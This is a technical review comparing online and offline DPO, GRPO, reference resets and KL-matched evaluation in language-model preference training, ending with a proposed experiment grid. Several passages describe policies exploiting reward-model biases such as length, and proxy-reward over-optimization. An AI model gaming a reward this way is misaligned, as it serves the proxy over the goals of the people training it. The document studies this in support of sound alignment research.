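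The published table's column headings appear to be in the wrong order, so the table above corrects them. The paper reports standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and confidence intervals for Arena-Hard, but the printed headings give each benchmark one column with standard errors and one with confidence intervals. Another table in the paper repeats some of the GPT-4o scores under the right names. The text's relative gains for online over offline DPO, 56.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.6% on Arena-Hard, also seem to have been calculated using the wrong headings. With the right ones, they are about 57.8% and 44.4%.

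Online DPO leads offline DPO by 29.9 and 23.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 21.8 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Both methods used the same β and reference model, so neither setting can explain these gaps.

A single β may not suit both runs equally well, though. In the equalizer sweep by Stylianou and colleagues, the same β often suited online GRPO but not offline DPO, although those runs also used different losses. A fairer test would tune β separately for offline and online DPO, but this would probably not close a gap of this size. In the earlier sweeps on chat models that used their own starting checkpoint as the reference, changing β moved AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 4 points unless the model collapsed.

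Repetition is a more serious concern. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates amount to about 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Online DPO gets a new pair for each prompt on every pass. If the offline run stored only one pair per prompt, it kept training on the same 1,000 pairs, and part of online DPO's gain may come from having more pairs rather than newer ones. A control run could test this by drawing 48 pairs per prompt from the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues did choose each run's best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overtraining.

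Fresh data also lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases as training goes on. Answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias toward length. They adjusted for length when choosing checkpoints, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it, so length alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points on that benchmark.

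The benefit doesn't grow steadily with freshness. Regenerating responses every 5 or 10 updates gave nearly the full gain on most measures. A run that regenerated them every 100 updates was too unstable to use, although the same interval had worked well on mathematics with an updated reference model and a β ten times as large.

### What "similar performance" means for DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that online DPO and GRPO perform comparably. On mathematics, their scores differ by less than a point on each test. On instruction following, online DPO leads by 7.9, 5.1 and 3.7 points on three measures, and GRPO leads by 3.9 on the fourth. The two are comparable there only in that neither leads on every measure and both score far above offline DPO.

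This doesn't mean the methods are equally good under equal regularization. On mathematics, DPO used β = 0.1 and a moving reference, while GRPO used β = 0.001 and a fixed one. On instruction following, both used a fixed reference, with β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. These β values aren't comparable across the two losses.

GRPO's group size affected the result more than the choice between the two losses. On Math500, GRPO scored 55.7% with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. It trailed online DPO by 0.6 points with groups of eight, but would have trailed by 3.0 with groups of four.

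The tie on mathematics is also less surprising than it looks, because the two losses nearly coincide in these runs. With a reference reset at every step, every DPO pair has weight β/2, as shown earlier. Write g for the gradient of a response's log-probability. Each pair combines a random correct response with a random incorrect one, so DPO's average update for a prompt is

(β/2) · ( average g of correct responses − average g of incorrect responses )

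The GRPO loss in these experiments doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation or by response length. If a share p of the n responses is correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − p and each incorrect one −p. Leaving out the small KL penalty, the sum over the group is

n · p(1 − p) · ( average g of correct responses − average g of incorrect responses )

For any one prompt, both losses therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, but they weight prompts differently. In groups of eight responses, GRPO gives a prompt with four correct answers 2.3 times the weight of a prompt with one, while DPO weights them equally. DPO's update is also noisier because it uses only two responses.

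Two additional experiments fit this explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct response with every incorrect one, and separately added GRPO's loss to this version of DPO. Neither change made a substantial difference. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about DPO in its usual form, where a fixed reference constrains the policy.

### Stored data with a moving reference

The closest published experiment to the missing run is on instruction following. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that takes single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. Their offline runs used 10,000 pairs of stored responses from a separate copy of the same model.

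The online runs used prompts from the same dataset. The current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, with a new round of 1,024 prompts roughly every 32 updates. Liu and colleagues scored the responses with the reward model that had labeled the stored data, paired the best with the worst, and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. They added 22% more prompts to make up for the dropped pairs, so all runs used about the same amount of data. This largely avoids the problem of repetition.

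β was the same in every run of a given loss, at 0.1 for DPO, 0.01 for GRPO and 0.25 for KTO. But the online runs reset their reference model at the start of each of their 12 rounds, while the offline runs never reset it. By the β/k rule, online DPO's β of 0.1 is therefore comparable to about 0.008 in a run without resets. Offline DPO trained at the full 0.1, well above the 0.003 that Gorbatovski and colleagues found worked best for offline DPO on a similar model.

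For GRPO, the difference is even larger. To save memory, Liu and colleagues used a single model both as π_old in the ratio ρ and as the reference in the KL penalty. In the offline run, this model stayed at the starting checkpoint, so clipping limited the total drift from that checkpoint instead of the change on one batch. With their clipping range, raising the probability of a token in a good response no longer improved the clipped objective once the token was 1.5 times as likely as at the start. This limit, rather than stale data, may explain part of offline GRPO's weakness.

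Their "humanline" versions of the losses make two changes. The first resets the reference every k updates, to the policy as it was just before the latest update. With k = 1, the reference is always one update behind. The second clips the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability of each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it. Tokens outside this range receive no gradient. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

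| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |

With the modified losses, stored data did as well as fresh data. For DPO, the two offline runs had the same learning rate and gradient limit, so the 6.75-point difference between them comes from the two changes. Liu and colleagues also tested the changes separately. The modified loss was no better than ordinary offline training without the resets, while the resets alone recovered most of the gap.

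That is strong evidence that, in this setup, most of the apparent benefit of fresh data came from the moving reference. Resets may not be the only way to get this benefit, since a much lower β with a fixed reference might also have helped offline DPO.

Liu and colleagues explain their results with prospect theory, a behavioral economics account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that clipping imitates a human bias and that fresh samples resemble what people expect a model to write. The scores don't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that the offline runs were too tightly constrained.

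Online DPO and online GRPO are almost tied here as well. GRPO's groups contained only two responses, so the advantages were 1 and −1. At the start of each round, when the policy and the reference are equal, both losses raise the probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one with equal strength. This design made the runs comparable, but it kept GRPO from learning from larger groups and from the size of the rewards.

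The gap also didn't close on every measure. On Gemma2-27B, humanline DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 67.45 with stored responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only 56.27 with those from Llama-3-8B. Online DPO scored 66.49. Without the correction, online DPO led the better of the two offline runs by 74.22 to 61.37. Uncorrected win rates favor long answers, so this lead probably overstates the difference, but it is too large to ignore. Stored data also worked worse when the starting model assigned the responses low probability. A moving reference seems to replace fresh responses best when the stored ones resemble what the policy would generate.

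Liu and colleagues found that the resets in TR-DPO, which copy the policy after an update, worked much worse than their own. The comparison is hard to interpret because they give the TR-DPO reset interval as 1,024 steps, but 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 make only about 310 updates. Unless a step means a training example, the reference was never reset.

The mathematics experiments varied how fresh the data was in GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One run sampled new responses at every step, and another sampled 64 times as many responses every 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with the older responses, but the humanline version, at the same 64-step interval, matched the fully online run at 59.3% on Math500. Resetting the reference model at every update made the reward collapse, while any interval from 12 to 24 updates worked.

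### Changing only the responses

Some other studies come closer to varying the responses alone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO at β = 0.01. All runs reset the reference between rounds, and one preference model labeled all the data. In each round, a model trained either on stored responses from UltraFeedback or on its own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

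| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Stored | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Stored, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |

After a first round on stored responses, Llama-3 gained 12.84 points from a second round on its own responses and 0.10 from a second round on more stored ones. Both second rounds started from the same model and used it as the reference, so regularization can't explain the difference. Resetting the reference didn't help when the second round also used stored responses.

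This seems to contradict *Humanline*, where resets made stored data far more useful. But Sun and colleagues reset the reference once, while *Humanline* reset it at every update and also clipped the token ratios. TR-DPO also gained little in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. Occasional resets seem to help little when training on stored data, and the large gains in *Humanline* may depend on very frequent resets, the clipping or a weak baseline.

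For the other two models, training on their own responses was not always better than training on stored ones. Zephyr improved more than twice as much with stored responses in the first round, but much more with its own in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples and benefits from its own responses only once they are good enough. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses in both runs shown here.

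These results concern the source of the responses more than their age. Each model wrote its own responses before the round began, and Lanchantin and colleagues call a single round on such responses offline DPO. An "offline" baseline can therefore use either the model's own responses or responses from another source, and for Llama-3 this choice made a difference of 6.3 points.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and varied only the age of the responses, by changing how many updates the policy made before the generator received its new weights. Each method kept its own reference schedule. As the number of updates rose from 8 to 128, GRPO's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 42.6% to 39.0%. β and the reference were the same throughout, so fresher data did help GRPO. Correcting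 for the age of the responses with truncated probability ratios improved GRPO's score at 128 updates.

Their own method, GGPO, stayed near 46% over the same range. It compares the responses in a group by their reward minus β times the log-ratio between policy and reference, and it doesn't use π_old. So the effect of stale data depends on the loss function, and DPO may not lose accuracy as GRPO did.

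GGPO depends far more on its reference model than on fresh responses. It scored 46.6% when the reference was reset every 160 updates, but only 33.0% when the reference stayed fixed. The main comparison used these resets for GGPO and a fixed reference for GRPO, so GGPO's 3.9-point lead also reflects this difference. If both had used a fixed reference, GRPO would have won by almost 10 points. A fixed reference probably matters much less to GRPO than to a loss that uses the log-ratio to compare responses, because GRPO uses the reference only in a small penalty, weighted by β = 0.01.

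Online DPO can also do worse than offline DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit an external reward model's biases. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin et al. and Liu et al. also used external reward models and saw large gains. The difference might arise because the reward model judges Danish less reliably than English, a problem that fresh responses can't fix.

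## Should methods be compared at equal β, at equal KL, or each at its best?

The right rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal β works for measuring the effect of fresh data when the loss stays the same. Someone choosing between DPO and GRPO needs to see each at its best under a stated tuning budget. Comparing methods at equal KL shows how good a model each produces at a given distance from the starting checkpoint, which can help explain a difference in scores.

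| Rule | Question it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal β | What happens if one part of the recipe changes and β stays the same? | Between losses, because the same β constrains them differently |
| Each at its best | Which method gives the better model for a given tuning effort? | When budgets differ, or when the metric for picking the best run is unreliable |
| Equal KL | Which method gives the better model at a given distance from the start? | When there are only one or two points per method, or when KL is itself affected by the choice under study |

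Comparing methods at equal β is unreliable even when their losses are closely related. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models offline with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar loss that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. At the same β, IPO models generally ended closer to the reference model than DPO models. The mismatch is much worse between DPO and GRPO, since GRPO can still train a model at β = 0, where DPO has no learning signal.

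### Picking the best run

Comparing each method at its best avoids having to match β, but the result depends on how many settings the researchers try and how they choose among them. DPO's training statistics are a poor basis for that choice. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was strongly related to the win rate. A team that picks β by validation loss may therefore miss DPO's best setting by a wide margin.

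Scores from a learned reward model can mislead too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) ran an earlier version of the gold-model test that Ackermann and colleagues used. The score from the proxy reward model used in training kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Choosing the run with the highest proxy score would favor a policy optimized past the point where the gold score peaked.

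The comparison also depends on which checkpoints are used. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs by Rafailov and colleagues, models with a weak KL constraint did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Comparing each run's best checkpoint, rather than its last, would avoid penalizing those runs for training too long.

### Why equal KL needs a curve

Rafailov and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, although the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1B model moved further than the larger ones at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

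Gao and colleagues had found a formula for such curves in reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in score is

R(d) = d · ( a − b · log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula also fits offline methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than having enough points on both sides of the peak.

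A single point per method can be very misleading. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the same Reddit task and reported these averages over three seeds:

| Method | Win rate | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.6% | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 16.8 |

DR-PO is a version of PPO that starts generating partway through summaries written by people. DR-PO and PPO ended at almost the same KL, so their 7.9-point gap is close to a comparison at equal KL. The gap between PPO and DPO isn't, because DPO ended at more than twice their KL. DPO may have been well past its peak, in which case a larger β or an earlier checkpoint could have scored higher at a KL of 16. Its curve may instead lie below PPO's at every KL, and a single DPO result isn't enough to tell which is true.

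### The online lead at equal KL

The most detailed example of an equal-KL comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). It used the same IPO loss and fixed reference for online and offline training, so no difference in loss or reference could explain the results.

Tang and colleagues used four public preference datasets of summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and pairs of chatbot answers from Chat Arena. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled the response pairs. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. For the online runs, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on the pairs and used it to label fresh responses. The gold model then compared every policy's answers with those of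 a fixed strong baseline.

On all four datasets, the scores of both online and offline policies rose and then fell as KL increased. The online policies generally scored higher at equal KL and reached a higher peak. Their lead was large on summaries and helpful dialogue, and smaller at the peak on the other two datasets.

Unequal tuning can't easily explain this result, because the offline runs were tuned more. All the online runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1, which earlier work had tuned on summaries. For offline training, Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, and pooled the results. The offline curve therefore drew on more runs, so its highest points were also more likely to be inflated by chance.

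The two kinds of run differed in more than the age of their responses. The online runs had a continuous supply of new pairs labeled by the proxy, while the offline runs reused a limited set labeled by the gold model. To remove both differences, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. Without shuffling, the offline run would have repeated the online run exactly, since it would start from the same model and make the same updates. With shuffling, it did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, which agrees with the finding that semi-online training works about as well as fully online training.

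This is strong evidence that how well the responses match the current policy matters in itself, at least for IPO. The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled pairs nearly closed the gap.

### Other explanations for the lead

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because its responses are poor. They generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, and had the gold model label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, so the responses' similarity to the output of the policy being trained seems to matter more than their quality.

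The proxy preference model ranks the training pairs more accurately than the offline policies do through their log-ratios (70% to 90% compared with 60% to 70%), which could also explain why the online policies wrote better answers. But higher accuracy didn't go with better answers. The online policies ranked fewer than half of these pairs correctly, and among offline runs accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

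The results were mixed when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. Online training still led on most datasets, but offline training matched it on Chat Arena, and the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as fresh ones. The variety of the responses may explain the online lead with this loss, although it explains little of the lead under IPO.

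Larger policies narrowed the gap but did not close it. On two of three datasets, training on shuffled pairs came much closer to online training at 11 billion parameters than at 770 million, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is fundamentally important, but the results are also consistent with data coverage mattering more in larger models.

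Later experiments support parts of this picture. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in offline training with Llama-3.2-3B. Online DPO's large lead on instruction following, described in the previous section, is also in the direction Tang and colleagues reported, but it was measured at only one β, so we can't tell how much of it would remain at equal KL.

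### When KL is part of the effect

The main objection to comparing methods at equal KL is that fresh data can change how far a policy moves. If fresh data improves a model partly by preventing harmful drift, the comparison leaves out that benefit.

Suppose online and offline training follow the same curve of score against KL, with a score of 60 at 10 nats and 50 at 30 nats. At the same β, the online run stops at 10 nats and the offline run continues to 30. Online training therefore scores 10 points higher at equal β and the same at equal KL. Both results are correct, but the first measures the total effect of switching to fresh data, while the second measures only the part that doesn't depend on KL. If the developer can stop the offline run at 10 nats, the methods also tie when each is compared at its best.

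Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of effect. They argue that DPO and IPO regularize the policy properly only on fresh data. For small margins h, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · h + (β²/8) · h²

The term with h rewards a larger margin, and the term with h² limits it. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of h² points in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Online DPO's loss therefore includes something like a KL penalty.

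With stored responses, the h² term limits only the margin, which, as shown earlier, does little to constrain the probability of other text. The model can therefore drift during offline training toward responses that have no labels.

The argument applies only approximately to DPO, because the full loss has no finite minimum for a single pair, whereas the quadratic approximation has one at βh = 2. The argument is exact for IPO, because expanding the squared error gives h² − h/β plus a constant, so it fits the experiments by Tang and colleagues especially well. Their online and offline runs used the same kind of reference and loss, but only the online runs had a term that tracked the current policy's KL divergence, so holding β and the reference fixed doesn't hold regularization completely fixed.

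This could also explain part of the online methods' lead at equal KL. A policy that moves probability to unlabeled text increases its KL without necessarily improving its answers. Policies matched on KL have drifted from the reference model by the same amount, but they can still differ in the direction of that drift.

### Testing the regularization explanation

To correct the problem without fresh samples, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

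[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

This technique, called importance sampling, gives more weight to stored responses that the current policy is likely to write. In theory, it reproduces the online loss on average if the stored responses come from the reference model and cover everything the policy might write. The weights can become very large, so the method caps them.

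Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, IS-DPO, with ordinary DPO and three other regularized versions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs with β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and three seeds, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. At β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO stayed at a KL of about 30 nats and didn't decline. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the others and scored higher.

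In separate runs at β = 0.05, the gains over ordinary DPO were smaller:

| Test | DPO | IS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| The same dialogues, reward model as judge | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.39 | 5.44 |

The experiments show that IS-DPO's weights can reduce over-optimization in offline training. None of the compared methods trained online, so the results don't establish that faulty regularization causes the online-offline gap. An online DPO run with the same β and reward model would show how much of the gap IS-DPO closes.

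The improvement may also have a simpler cause, an early-stopping effect that Nguyen and colleagues describe. They observed that the weights shrink during training. If both responses in a pair become ten times less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.01, and the pair contributes almost nothing. Stopping ordinary DPO at its best checkpoint would be a useful control because it would separate the benefit of stopping from that of a better KL estimate.

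### Other limits of KL as a yardstick

KL measures how much a policy has changed, including changes that have nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using it to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Their example is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the model and to over-optimize it. It still reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n in their experiments, so an algorithm that looks inefficient by KL can produce the better model.

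KL also grows with the length of the response. Tang and colleagues sum it over all tokens, so an average KL of 0.05 nats per token gives 2.5 nats for a 50-token summary and 25 for a 500-token answer. If online training makes answers longer, total KL rises even if KL per token stays the same. But a policy can lower its KL per token by adding text that the reference model would also have written. Papers should therefore report total KL, KL per token and average response length.

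KL values from different reference models aren't comparable either. Tang and colleagues make this point about their policies of different sizes, which each had their own starting checkpoint. For the same reason, a comparison that includes reference resets has to measure every run's KL from the common starting checkpoint. Reverse and forward KL can also rank two policies differently.

Nguyen and colleagues print their KL estimator with one of its ratios upside down. As printed, it would give 1.73 nats instead of 0.47 for the two-answer example at β = 0.5. This may be only a misprint, but it is a good reason to check the code before comparing KL values from two papers.

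### A feasible experiment

A single experiment can apply all three rules. Mathematics with a reliable checker would be a good first task, because it could include the offline run with a moving reference that is missing from the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. The full grid has 207 runs:

| Loss | Responses | Reference | β values × learning rates × seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | offline | fixed | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
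| DPO | offline | reset | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| DPO | online | fixed | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| DPO | online | reset | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| GRPO, β > 0 | online | fixed | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| GRPO, β > 0 | online | reset | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | online | none | 1 × 3 × 3 | 9 |

At β = 0, GRPO's loss doesn't contain the reference model, so it needs only one group of runs. This leaves 144 runs for DPO and 63 for GRPO.

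Reasonable values of β would be 0.004, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO, and 0, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05 for GRPO. The positive values are a factor of five apart because four evenly spaced resets divide a run into five rounds, which by the β/k rule is like dividing β by five. A DPO run with resets at β = 0.1 should therefore have about the same optimum as one with a fixed reference at β = 0.02, and the grid includes both. For GRPO the match is only approximate. Each loss should have its own three learning rates, since equal rates don't produce equal updates.

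All runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, checker and number of updates. To avoid the repetition problem described earlier, the offline runs also need as many different pairs per prompt as the online runs, all generated by the starting model.

The grid then supports these comparisons:

| Effect | Runs to compare | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | online and offline DPO | β, learning rate and reference rule |
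| Reference resets | runs with and without resets | loss, data, learning rate and β |
| Resets beyond a looser constraint | resets at β, fixed reference at β/5 | loss, data and learning rate |
| Whether resets can replace fresh data | the fresh-data effect with and without resets | β and learning rate |
| Loss | online DPO and online GRPO, each at its best | reference rule and number of settings |

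The losses can be compared only in online training, because the grid has no offline GRPO. The comparison is between complete methods, including how each one uses the sampled responses. Plotting score against KL for both methods would show whether the better one also scores higher at equal KL, but only over the range of KL that both reach.

For every run, researchers should save about ten checkpoints and report accuracy, response length, and KL from the starting model, both per response and per token. They should select checkpoints on one set of problems and report scores on another. They should also report runs that collapse, GPU-hours, and each method's expected best score for smaller tuning budgets.

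Three seeds are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two settings with three seeds each has a standard error of 1.6 points. Averaging the fresh-data effect over all 12 combinations of β and learning rate would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points. But that average could mostly reflect settings no one would use, so it shouldn't replace the comparison at good settings.

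The full grid is manageable for a small model. It would take about 400 GPU-hours, plus generation of the stored responses and evaluation, based on the OXRL study's run times for 1.5-billion-parameter models and assuming online DPO needs as much compute as GRPO.

Most of the savings can come from repeating only the best settings with new seeds. Running every setting once takes 69 runs. For each reference rule, researchers can then run the best offline DPO setting and the best online DPO setting in both data regimes, with three new seeds each. This adds 24 runs, and repeating GRPO's best setting under each reference rule adds six. The total is 99 runs and about 190 GPU-hours. The final estimates should use only the new seeds, because a winning setting's first score was probably due in part to luck.

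Checkpoints can also replace some values of β. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL. The penalty only changed how far along the curve a run went, much like stopping it earlier. They caution that this may depend on the hyperparameters, and it may not hold for DPO. A pilot with two values of β would show whether the checkpoints fall on one curve. If they do, two values may be enough to draw it, although the comparisons at equal β would cover a narrower range.
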